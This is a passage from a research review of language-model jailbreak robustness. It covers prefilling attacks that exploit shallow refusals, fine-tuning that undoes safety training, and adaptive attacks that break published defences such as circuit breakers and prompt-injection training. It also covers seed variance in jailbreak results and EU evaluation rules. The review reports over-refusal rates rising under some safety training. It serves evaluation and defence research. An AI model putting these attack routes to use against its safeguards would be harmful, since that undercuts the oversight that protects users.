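To see why this is a weakness, write the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ as

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

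where $h_1$ is the answer's first token. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. But someone who supplies the first token removes that factor, and the second may be almost as large as it was in the base model. With five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data encourages the shortcut. People don't naturally write answers that start harmful and then turn into refusals, so the data contains few examples of recovery. Reinforcement learning does little to correct this, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

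Lyu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why training acts most strongly on the opening of an answer. In next-token training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If $p$ is 0.1 for the first word of a refusal and 0.9 for the tenth, the push on the first word is nine times as large. Their proof assumes that $p$ gets close to 1 later in the answer. They measured values nearer 0.5, so the training signal should weaken after the opening but not disappear.

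### Teaching a model to recover

One obvious remedy is to train on the missing examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model had to produce the refusal after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Training looped models to refuse at random depths is a similar idea, but it varies the number of loops instead of tokens. The table shows attack success rates before and after training.

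| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training almost removed the weakness it targeted and reduced general helpfulness only slightly. It helped less against GCG, which still succeeded on nearly one request in five.

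Developers may be able to strengthen safety behaviour without new examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which preference training (DPO) presented its examples and measured how strongly the trained models suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Total suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, so the effect wasn't limited to the opening of the answer. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains models to adopt a safe role. It reports that, for most of the base models tested, supplying the start of an answer raised attack success less after this training than after standard fine-tuning.

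Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage can redirect an answer even after a long stretch of refusal, so deeper refusals aren't enough, and a model also needs to recover when the text turns harmful midway. The model often has the information it needs to do this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. The activations at those tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the further the answer had gone. As in the looped and state-space models, detecting harm evidently isn't enough to produce a refusal.

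Shallow training also makes refusals easy to undo. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues restricted how far the fine-tuning could change predictions for the first five tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6%. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose this restriction, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it.

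### Training against disturbed activations

At each step, latent adversarial training searches for a change to the model's internal activations that would make the model comply with a harmful request, then trains it to refuse despite that change. Developers therefore don't need to collect a large set of jailbreak prompts.

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own version with four earlier ones on the same three chat models, using the same fine-tuning setup. The jailbreak scores below are averages over seven attacks, using StrongREJECT's 0-to-100 scale for how harmful and useful the answers are. The last three columns give the share of harmless but sensitive requests that each model refused.

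| Model | Score, original | Score, earlier methods | Score, new method | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, earlier methods | Over-refusal, new method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 10.9–12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 3.3–4.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 8.7–10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 15.4–21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.3–7.2 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 27.4–38.4% | 19.5% |

Before the extra training, Mistral's score was more than three times Llama's. After training with the new method, all three models were within 1.2 points of each other. All are dense transformers of similar size, and the same training nearly eliminated the gap, so most of the gap probably came from differences in their original safety training. However, scores this close to zero leave little room for differences. Llama's over-refusal rate also nearly doubled under the new method and nearly quadrupled under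 the worst of the earlier methods.

Chen and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to the variety of ways it disturbs the model's activations. Earlier methods disturb them in one direction at a time, whereas theirs learns 512 directions that push the model towards different kinds of harmful answer. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, which they take as evidence that variety matters more than number. But they compared these 64 only with the full set, a single direction and no disturbance. Separating the effect of variety from that of number would require a run with 64 similar directions.

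### What happens when the attacker goes second

None of the attacks behind these results were redesigned to beat the new training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, with attacks adapted to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

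Circuit breakers is a defence that trains a model to divert its activations when they start to resemble those that produce harmful answers. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported that it cut compliance with harmful requests by an average of 87% on Mistral-7B and 90% on Llama-3-8B. A later attack, which used reinforcement learning to improve on failed attempts, succeeded against the defence on 100% of HarmBench requests. For MetaSecAlign, which trains models to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% under a benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% under adaptive ones.

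Defences that leave the weights alone did no better. For two that rearrange or mark up the prompt, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. Three of the four separate filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who together succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for automated search.

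Nasr and colleagues draw on experience with image classifiers to explain why the trained defences failed. Training on a fixed collection of attacks mostly protects against that collection. Training has given meaningful protection only when it searched for new attacks on the current model at every step, and even then only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Latent adversarial training also searches at every step, but for disturbances to activations rather than for prompts. It might therefore hold up better than circuit breakers did, but the scores from Chen and colleagues can't confirm this because their attacks weren't adapted to the defences.

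Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures for the 12 defences can't be used to rank them, because the benchmarks differ. The attackers also had large computing budgets, and the study didn't measure how much extra work each defence made for them. Two defences with the same 96% attack success rate could differ tenfold in the work needed to break them.

### The same data, two ways of training

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) offer more encouraging results in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. Their method, ACT, uses pairs of prompts, one a plain harmful request and the other a disguised version of it. It trains the model to process the disguised request as the original model processed the plain one:

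$$L = \sum_{l,\,t} \left\lVert h_\theta(\text{disguised})_{l,t} - h_0(\text{plain})_{l,t} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$, $\theta$ marks the model in training, and 0 marks the original. The sum covers only about six tokens just before the answer, which the chat software adds identically to both prompts. If the original model refuses the plain request, the trained model should then refuse the disguised one too.

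Shah and colleagues compared ACT with BCT, which uses the same pairs but trains the model to reproduce the original model's written response to the plain prompt, including its reasoning. They tested both methods on five reasoning models and trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the undefended models, but almost never succeeded against ACT on three of the five. BCT was much less reliable, although the two methods were about equal on GPT-OSS-20B.

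Which of the two methods looked safer could also depend on whether the attacker adapted. In a prompt-injection version of the experiment, fixed attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT on one benchmark. Adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. The two models had the same architecture and original weights, and were trained on the same prompt pairs.

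ACT may be less robust than the near-zero results suggest. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model whose starting examples came from PAIR, which was also the source of many of the jailbreaks used to train ACT. Shah and colleagues didn't test attackers who can compute gradients from the weights. ACT also failed to stop most adaptive prompt injections on one model, Gemma-4-E4B.

### One architecture, 150 models

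Two models trained with the same recipe can differ by chance. Chang and colleagues measured this using DataDecide, an existing suite of small models. The suite includes 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of text sources and filters. Each recipe had three pretraining runs that differed only in their seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

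Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models with the same architecture. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and the judge WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not. This gave every model a non-refusal rate for each prompt.

To find out whether two models break on the same prompts, they computed the correlation between their lists. With only 20 responses per prompt, the lists are noisy. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 points, so even two identical models wouldn't have a correlation of 1. Chang and colleagues estimated the noise by checking how well the odd-numbered responses from a model agreed with its even-numbered ones. They turned this agreement into a reliability $\rho$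 for each model and corrected the measured correlation $r$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

For instance, a measured correlation of 0.77 between two models with reliabilities of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

The table gives the average corrected correlation and two simpler measures. A prompt counts as reliable if a model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time.

| What the two models share, besides architecture and safety data | Correlation | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model | Best attack template stays best |
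|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The same order held for all 25 recipes. The drop from a new run was slightly larger in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. It was almost unchanged when Chang and colleagues used different safety data.

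The pattern is distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Given one model from each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues matched every model from the second round of safety training to the correct run. Fifty random prompts were enough to do this 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe was much harder, and only 24 of 50 matches were correct.

Pretraining data may still matter. The 25 recipes are variations on five groups of large text collections, so a more drastic change, such as removing most harmful material, could have a bigger effect.

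### Jailbreaks mostly carry over, but rankings don't

Jailbreaks that work well on one model usually also work well on a model from a different training run on the same data. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a second. When the second model came from such a run, the prompts worked only about 7% less often, in relative terms. The 27% figure therefore does not mean that a jailbreak found on one model is nearly useless on another.

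The best template changes so often partly because several of the 91 templates could be nearly tied for first place, as each score rested on only 5 to 24 prompts. Even between models from the same pretraining run, the best template differed a third of the time. But even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run. A single checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to which attacks work best on an architecture.

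### How often each model breaks

Two models can fail on different prompts and still fail equally often. To study how often models fail, Chang and colleagues took each model's average non-refusal rate and calculated how much of the variance in that rate between models came from each source.

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
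| Order of the safety-training examples | 19% | 11–37% |

Data matters much more here than it did in determining which prompts work, but the intervals are too wide to rank the three sources with confidence. The two sources of chance together account for about half of the variance.

These percentages are shares of a fairly modest spread. After correction for the judge's errors, the average rate was 27.8%, and individual models ranged from 21.1% to 36.3%. Chen and colleagues gave Mistral extra safety training, which changed its score by far more than this spread, though on a different scale.

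The correction is large because WildGuard often mistakes refusals for compliance. In a sample of 383 responses, people labelled 29.7% as non-refusals and WildGuard labelled 54.9%. It caught nearly all the real non-refusals, but almost half of the responses it flagged were actually refusals. These errors could inflate the main result, since two models from the same run give very similar responses and WildGuard may make the same mistakes on both. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. With these labels, the correlation was still higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, by 0.156 compared with 0.203 using WildGuard's labels. The interval around the 0.156 difference runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the hand labels support the direction of the effect more than its size.

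### The same seed gives a different model

The seed doesn't fully explain differences between runs, because repeating it doesn't reproduce the model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with its original seed, code and data. After safety training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data and far below the 0.985 for models that share a pretraining run.

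The cause seems to be tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic. In a separate test, the weights of runs with the same seed differed by a few parts in a million at the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of training, the two full reruns were about 94% as far from the original model, measured by their weights, as runs with different seeds were from each other. Sharing only the initial weights or only the order of the data made no detectable difference to the correlation. Fixing the seed therefore does not remove chance from a comparison.

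### What one checkpoint per architecture can show

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two architectures and trains one model of each. Chang and colleagues found that a single model's average non-refusal rate has a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its recipe's average. If both architectures vary this much, the difference between the two models has a 95% margin of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 3.44 \approx 9.5 \text{ points}$$

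A gap of eight points could then easily be due to chance, even with thousands of prompts and identical data and safety training. With three pretraining runs per architecture, the standard error falls to 1.99 points and the margin to about 5.5. These figures use WildGuard's uncorrected labels, which gave an average rate of 52.8%. A more accurate judge would give lower rates and probably a smaller margin in points.

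When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of data recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite ranking from the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. Comparing architectures using one model of each could go wrong in the same way.

Many of the gaps between released models are larger than this. In *SAFEx*, for example, the dense and mixture-of-experts Qwen3 models were about 20 points apart under jailbreaks. If larger models vary about as much as these small ones, chance alone probably doesn't explain that gap, though differences in training still could.

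It is unknown whether larger models vary as much. The study stopped at 1 billion parameters because repeated pretraining takes so much computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each 7-billion-parameter run took about 15,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips. They also used only one family of pretraining runs and one safety-training method, so another architecture could be more or less sensitive to chance.

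Claims that two architectures have different weaknesses call for similar caution. Two dense models trained on the same data have a correlation of about 0.80 across the same prompts, so the same correlation between a dense model and a state-space model would not by itself show that architecture caused them to disagree.

Turning reasoning on and off in Qwen3, or changing the number of loops in Ouro, avoids part of this problem because the weights stay the same. Chance differences between pretraining runs can't explain why one checkpoint becomes less safe at a different setting. They could still affect how strongly another checkpoint would respond to the same change, and the studies of Qwen3 and Ouro cover only one pretraining run of each model.

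## How should evaluators weigh differences in architecture?

Evaluators have good reason to run new tests on a model with a new architecture, but they can seldom safely attribute a difference in results to the architecture. A comparison of two models reveals more about architecture when the models are otherwise similar, though even closely matched models can score several points apart because of chance in training.

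### Four kinds of comparison

The table lists four kinds of comparison, starting with the one that rules out the most alternative explanations.

| Comparison | Example | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, one setting changed | Ouro with four loops and with two | Anything that changes along with the setting |
| Different designs, same data and safety training | Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, though neither had safety training | Chance in training, or attacks that suit one design better |
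| Two models from one family | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B | Size, safety training, chance, attacks |
| Unrelated deployed systems | Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 | Data, size, safety training, settings, filters, chance, attacks |

Changing one setting gives the cleanest result, but this only works for features an operator can change, and no setting turns a transformer into a state-space model. The result may also be specific to the checkpoint. Cutting the loops from four to two raised harmful compliance fivefold in the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro Thinking model but hardly at all in the larger one, so the effect depends on how each model learned to use its loops.

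Evaluators can test architecture directly by training two designs on the same data, but they first have to decide how to match the models' sizes. A mixture-of-experts model can match a dense model in total parameters or in parameters used per token, but not both. Evaluators could therefore train two dense models, one matched each way. If the mixture-of-experts model were easier to jailbreak than both, neither measure of size could explain the gap. Attackers would also need to put equal effort into each design, since attacks borrowed from another design can make an unfamiliar one look safe.

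Comparing unrelated models can't show that architecture caused a gap in robustness, but it can weaken that explanation. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight have nearly the same expert layout, yet one jailbreak's success rate was 43 points higher on Moonlight, so gaps of that size evidently don't require a difference in architecture. For someone choosing between chat services, a comparison of deployed systems is the most useful of the four comparisons because it tests the products on offer.

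### A precedent from image recognition

Image recognition researchers had a similar argument around 2021. Several groups had reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, an older design that scans images with small filters. Some of these claims concerned adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to make the network misclassify them.

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks were unfair. A typical one compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, with a transformer that had 86 million. The two models had also trained on different data for different lengths of time. Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained both for the same length of time. ResNet-50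 then classified 76.9% of ordinary images correctly, and DeiT-S classified 76.8% correctly.

Neither network resisted a standard attack at all until it had adversarial training, in which it learns from images attacked during training. The table shows the share of images each network classified correctly after this training. PGD repeatedly adjusts the pixels to mislead the network, and AutoAttack combines several attack methods.

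| Network | Ordinary images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's activation function | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

An activation function is a simple formula that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. Replacing ResNet-50's usual activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the transformer's smooth one closed the whole gap in adversarial robustness between the two networks.

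Another attack pastes small textured patches onto the image. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 19.7%, but DeiT-S had trained on images that were distorted, blended or partly pasted over. When ResNet-50 trained on the same kinds of altered images, it reached 48.6%.

The transformer still scored 5 to 10 points higher on three sets of unusual images, such as blurred or stylised ones, that no attacker had tailored to the network. After further experiments, Bai and colleagues credited most of this advantage to the attention-like design. So architecture mattered for one kind of robustness, although the claim about adversarial attacks had failed.

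Later summaries can misstate what closed the robustness gap between ResNet-50 and the transformer. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) credits the transformer's optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and its altered training images. That fits the patch attack, where the altered images made the difference. But in adversarial training, the transformer's optimiser made ResNet-50's training collapse, and the altered images made it unstable. Changing the activation function helped instead. Bai and colleagues count the activation function as part of the training recipe, but it belongs to the architecture because it is part of the computation the network performs. Their result therefore doesn't show that architecture was irrelevant, though it is good evidence that attention wasn't responsible for the gap.

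The experiments also show that applying the same adversarial training to different architectures can make a comparison unfair. When Bai and colleagues first added it to each network's usual recipe, DeiT-S withstood a short PGD attack on only about 4% of images, compared with 39% for ResNet-50. DeiT-S reached 44% when the researchers phased in the altered images gradually over the first ten passes through the data, so the first result alone would have overstated the advantage of convolutional networks. Training DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe also stabilised training, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 6.6 points.

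A fair comparison of language model architectures would use the same data and the same examples of refusal, but tune the training settings for each architecture with equal care. Identical settings could put one architecture at a disadvantage.

### Six points between two architectures

Suppose an evaluator trains one model of each of two architectures in this way, and jailbreaks succeed on 30% of requests to one and 24% to the other. The experiments by Chang and colleagues with repeated training runs put the standard error of a single model's rate at 3.44 points. The standard error of the difference is

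$$\sqrt{3.44^2 + 3.44^2} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

With $n$ pretraining runs of each architecture, it shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The last column of the table gives the chance that the test would find a statistically significant gap if the true gap were six points.

| Runs per architecture | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval around a 6-point gap | Chance of detecting it |
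|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.9 | −3.5 to 15.5 | 23% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.5 to 11.5 | 57% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.1 to 9.9 | 86% |

An evaluator who tests one model of each architecture on enough prompts can say that the two checkpoints differ, but can't attribute the gap to architecture, because two equally robust architectures would produce a gap of six points or more about 22% of the time. With three training runs of each, the results only just rule out a difference of zero, and the true difference could be anywhere from half a point to eleven points.

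Even that conclusion assumes the evaluator already knows how much models vary between runs. If the evaluator has to estimate that variation from the six models in the experiment, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78, and the margin grows from 5.5 points to 7.8. The six-point gap is then no longer significant.

A single pair of models also tends to exaggerate the difference. Chang and colleagues found that the average rates for their 25 data recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the same as the error in measuring one model. If architectures differ from each other by similar amounts, the best estimate of the true gap is

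$$6 \times \frac{3.5^2}{3.5^2 + 3.44^2} \approx 3 \text{ points}$$

The other half of the observed gap is probably luck.

Repeating only the safety training takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, but it reduces the error less. Chang and colleagues roughly estimate that the pretraining run accounts for about five eighths of the chance variation between models with the same data. Even unlimited repeats of the safety training would therefore only reduce the error for one architecture from 3.44 to about 2.7 points.

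All these figures come from small models, so evaluators can use them to plan an experiment but should measure the variation again in the models they care about. This would take a lot of computing time, because six runs of each of two 7-billion-parameter designs, at 15,000 processor-hours per run, add up to 180,000 processor-hours.

The same uncertainty affects rules for approving a release. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a model if its attack success rate rises by more than 3 points on the attack techniques and types of content where models fail most. They set the limit to match the largest sampling error in their single-turn test. That limit is sensible for an update to a filter or system prompt, which doesn't change the weights. But if a newly pretrained model's rates on those attacks varied as much as the averages in the study by Chang and colleagues, it would exceed the limit about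 27% of the time by chance alone, even with an unchanged recipe.

### When to test again

Most changes to a model don't require a complete new evaluation, but the changes below can undermine earlier results even if the model's name and benchmark scores stay the same.

| Change | Why earlier results may not hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | Different jailbreaks may work best | A fresh search for jailbreaks |
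| Thinking switched on or off | It has made some models safer and others less safe | Both modes, with harmful and harmless requests |
| Fewer loops or experts | Refusals can weaken before general ability does | The lowest setting on offer, with and without jailbreaks |
| Compression to lower precision | It alters nearly all the weights slightly | The same prompts before and after |
| New method of generating text | Existing attacks may suit it badly | Attacks designed for the new method |

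Chang and colleagues advise that a model from a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, even when the data and safety training stay the same. When one attack template beat another by more than 20 points on one model, the order still reversed in 8.9% of comparisons with a model from a different run. Repeating safety training on the same base model, with only the order of the examples changed, reversed such leads just 0.05% of the time. New safety data is a bigger change than reordering the examples and also calls for new tests.

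Compression stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits, for example, a weight can take only 16 values before any rescaling. One reason to retest a model after compression is the analogy with running fewer loops or experts, which also saves computing resources and weakened refusals in some models that kept most of their general ability. Rounding the weights could also turn a refusal of a borderline request into compliance, or the reverse, when the model gives the two similar probabilities. The effect could be negligible for one compression method and serious for another, and a score on a knowledge test wouldn't show which.

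Testing every combination of settings quickly becomes too expensive. A looped model with two thinking modes, four loop counts, three levels of precision and three common system prompts has 72 configurations. Testing them all would cost $360,000 at about $5,000 each, which is roughly what FAR.AI's random search on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost. Starting from the default and changing one setting at a time would need only nine configurations and $45,000, but it would miss any weakness that appears only when two settings change together.

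Evaluators could look for such weaknesses with less testing by screening all 72 configurations with a short test, then using the rest of the budget for adaptive attacks on the few that look weakest. With 200 prompts per configuration, the margin of error is under 6 points when 20% of the attacks succeed, which is accurate enough to detect a jump like the one in the smaller Ouro Thinking model. The screening would take 14,400 responses, less than half as many as Cisco's single-turn test of 15 models. The prompts should include both plain requests and jailbreaks, because reducing the number of experts in Qwen1.5-MoE weakened it only against jailbreaks.

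Timm and colleagues narrowed down their jailbreak combinations in much the same way. This saves work, but a configuration that passes a short test may still fail against a better attack.

### What the rules ask for

The most detailed official rules are in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that sets out how companies can meet their legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, this chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's obligations for these models on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

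The code does treat architecture as a condition for relying on another model's safety assessment. A company can skip some steps, including independent external evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each type of risk, it has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
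- There is no known difference, including in "relevant architectural details", that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially.

The company must also know enough about the reference model's architecture and safeguards. It can assume it does for its own models, but for another developer's model it can assume this only if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. This largely rules out relying on a competitor's closed model.

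A change of architecture therefore requires a full assessment only if the company can foresee that it will raise the risk, and for most designs there is too little evidence to tell. A company that moved from a dense model to a mixture of experts could honestly report that it foresaw no increase, since nobody seems to have published a matched test of how the two respond to jailbreaks. But the code calls for a wide safety margin when information is missing, which an evaluator could reasonably read as a requirement to test the new design before relying on the old assessment.

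The benchmark condition gives little protection here, because a less capable model isn't necessarily better at refusing. The smaller Ouro Thinking model scores lower on maths with two loops than with four, so it could meet such a condition while giving harmful help far more often. Ouro is far too small for the code to cover, but a larger looped model could have the same problem, which the company would have to catch under the third condition.

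The code's triggers for a new assessment have a similar gap. Companies must update their report to the AI Office when a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, and the code gives an increase in run-time computation as one example. In looped and mixture-of-experts models, a decrease can be more dangerous. The general wording covers both, but a company that looked only at the example could overlook a decrease. A company that deliberately makes a material change must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

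Companies must also tell the AI Office about novel architectures, but the code's example mentions only those that improve efficiency or capability, not those that affect robustness. The code also covers anything that makes safeguards less effective, such as a reasoning trace that is harder for people to read. That could apply to looped models, which do extra computation without writing any text for a monitor to check.

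Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, seems to be less specific. Conley and Chang report that its AI Risk Management Framework and accompanying generative AI profile call for adversarial testing, but don't specify whether it should include multi-turn attacks or how evaluators should break down the results. They make the same criticism of the EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, some of which will apply from December 2027.

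Companies also have a lot of freedom in how they follow the EU code. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that companies' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Companies have also focused on evaluating the standard public product, and have been less consistent in evaluating other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users special access.

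### The deployed system or the bare model?

The main argument for testing only the finished product, and not also the model without its filters, is that attackers face the finished product. In SecureBio's test of an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant, classifiers produced nearly all the refusals, so a ranking based on the model without them would have been badly wrong about how much help a customer could get.

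Judging only the product also leaves developers free to choose how to protect it. The minimum standard that Timm and colleagues propose works largely this way. It requires reasonable safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak reliably gets dangerous help. A developer could meet it with better refusals, better filters or both. Scoring the bare model separately might push companies to train models to refuse more, and therefore to over-refuse more, when a precise filter would work better.

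Evaluators also have reason to test the bare model, because filters can hide a serious weakness. Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to an aircraft that can land after one engine fails. By the same reasoning, an airline needs to know whether each engine works, because a plane flying on one engine may seem fine until that engine stops. A filter can fail, and the company can change it without telling anyone. Other businesses may also build on the model with different safeguards, and trusted users may have access with some restrictions removed.

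Evaluators can learn different things from different versions of the bare model. Under the EU code, evaluation teams should have adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model trained to assist without the usual refusals. Testing that version shows what an attacker could obtain if every protection failed, but it reveals little about how hard the refusals are to overcome, because few remain. To study refusals or compare architectures, evaluators need a version that has its safety training but no filters. The code also lists access to activations and gradients where appropriate, which evaluators would need to adapt attacks to an unfamiliar design.

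The argument for testing only the deployed system largely fails for open-weight models, because they have no single deployed system. The developer can test the product it hosts, but an attacker will pick whichever configuration refuses least.
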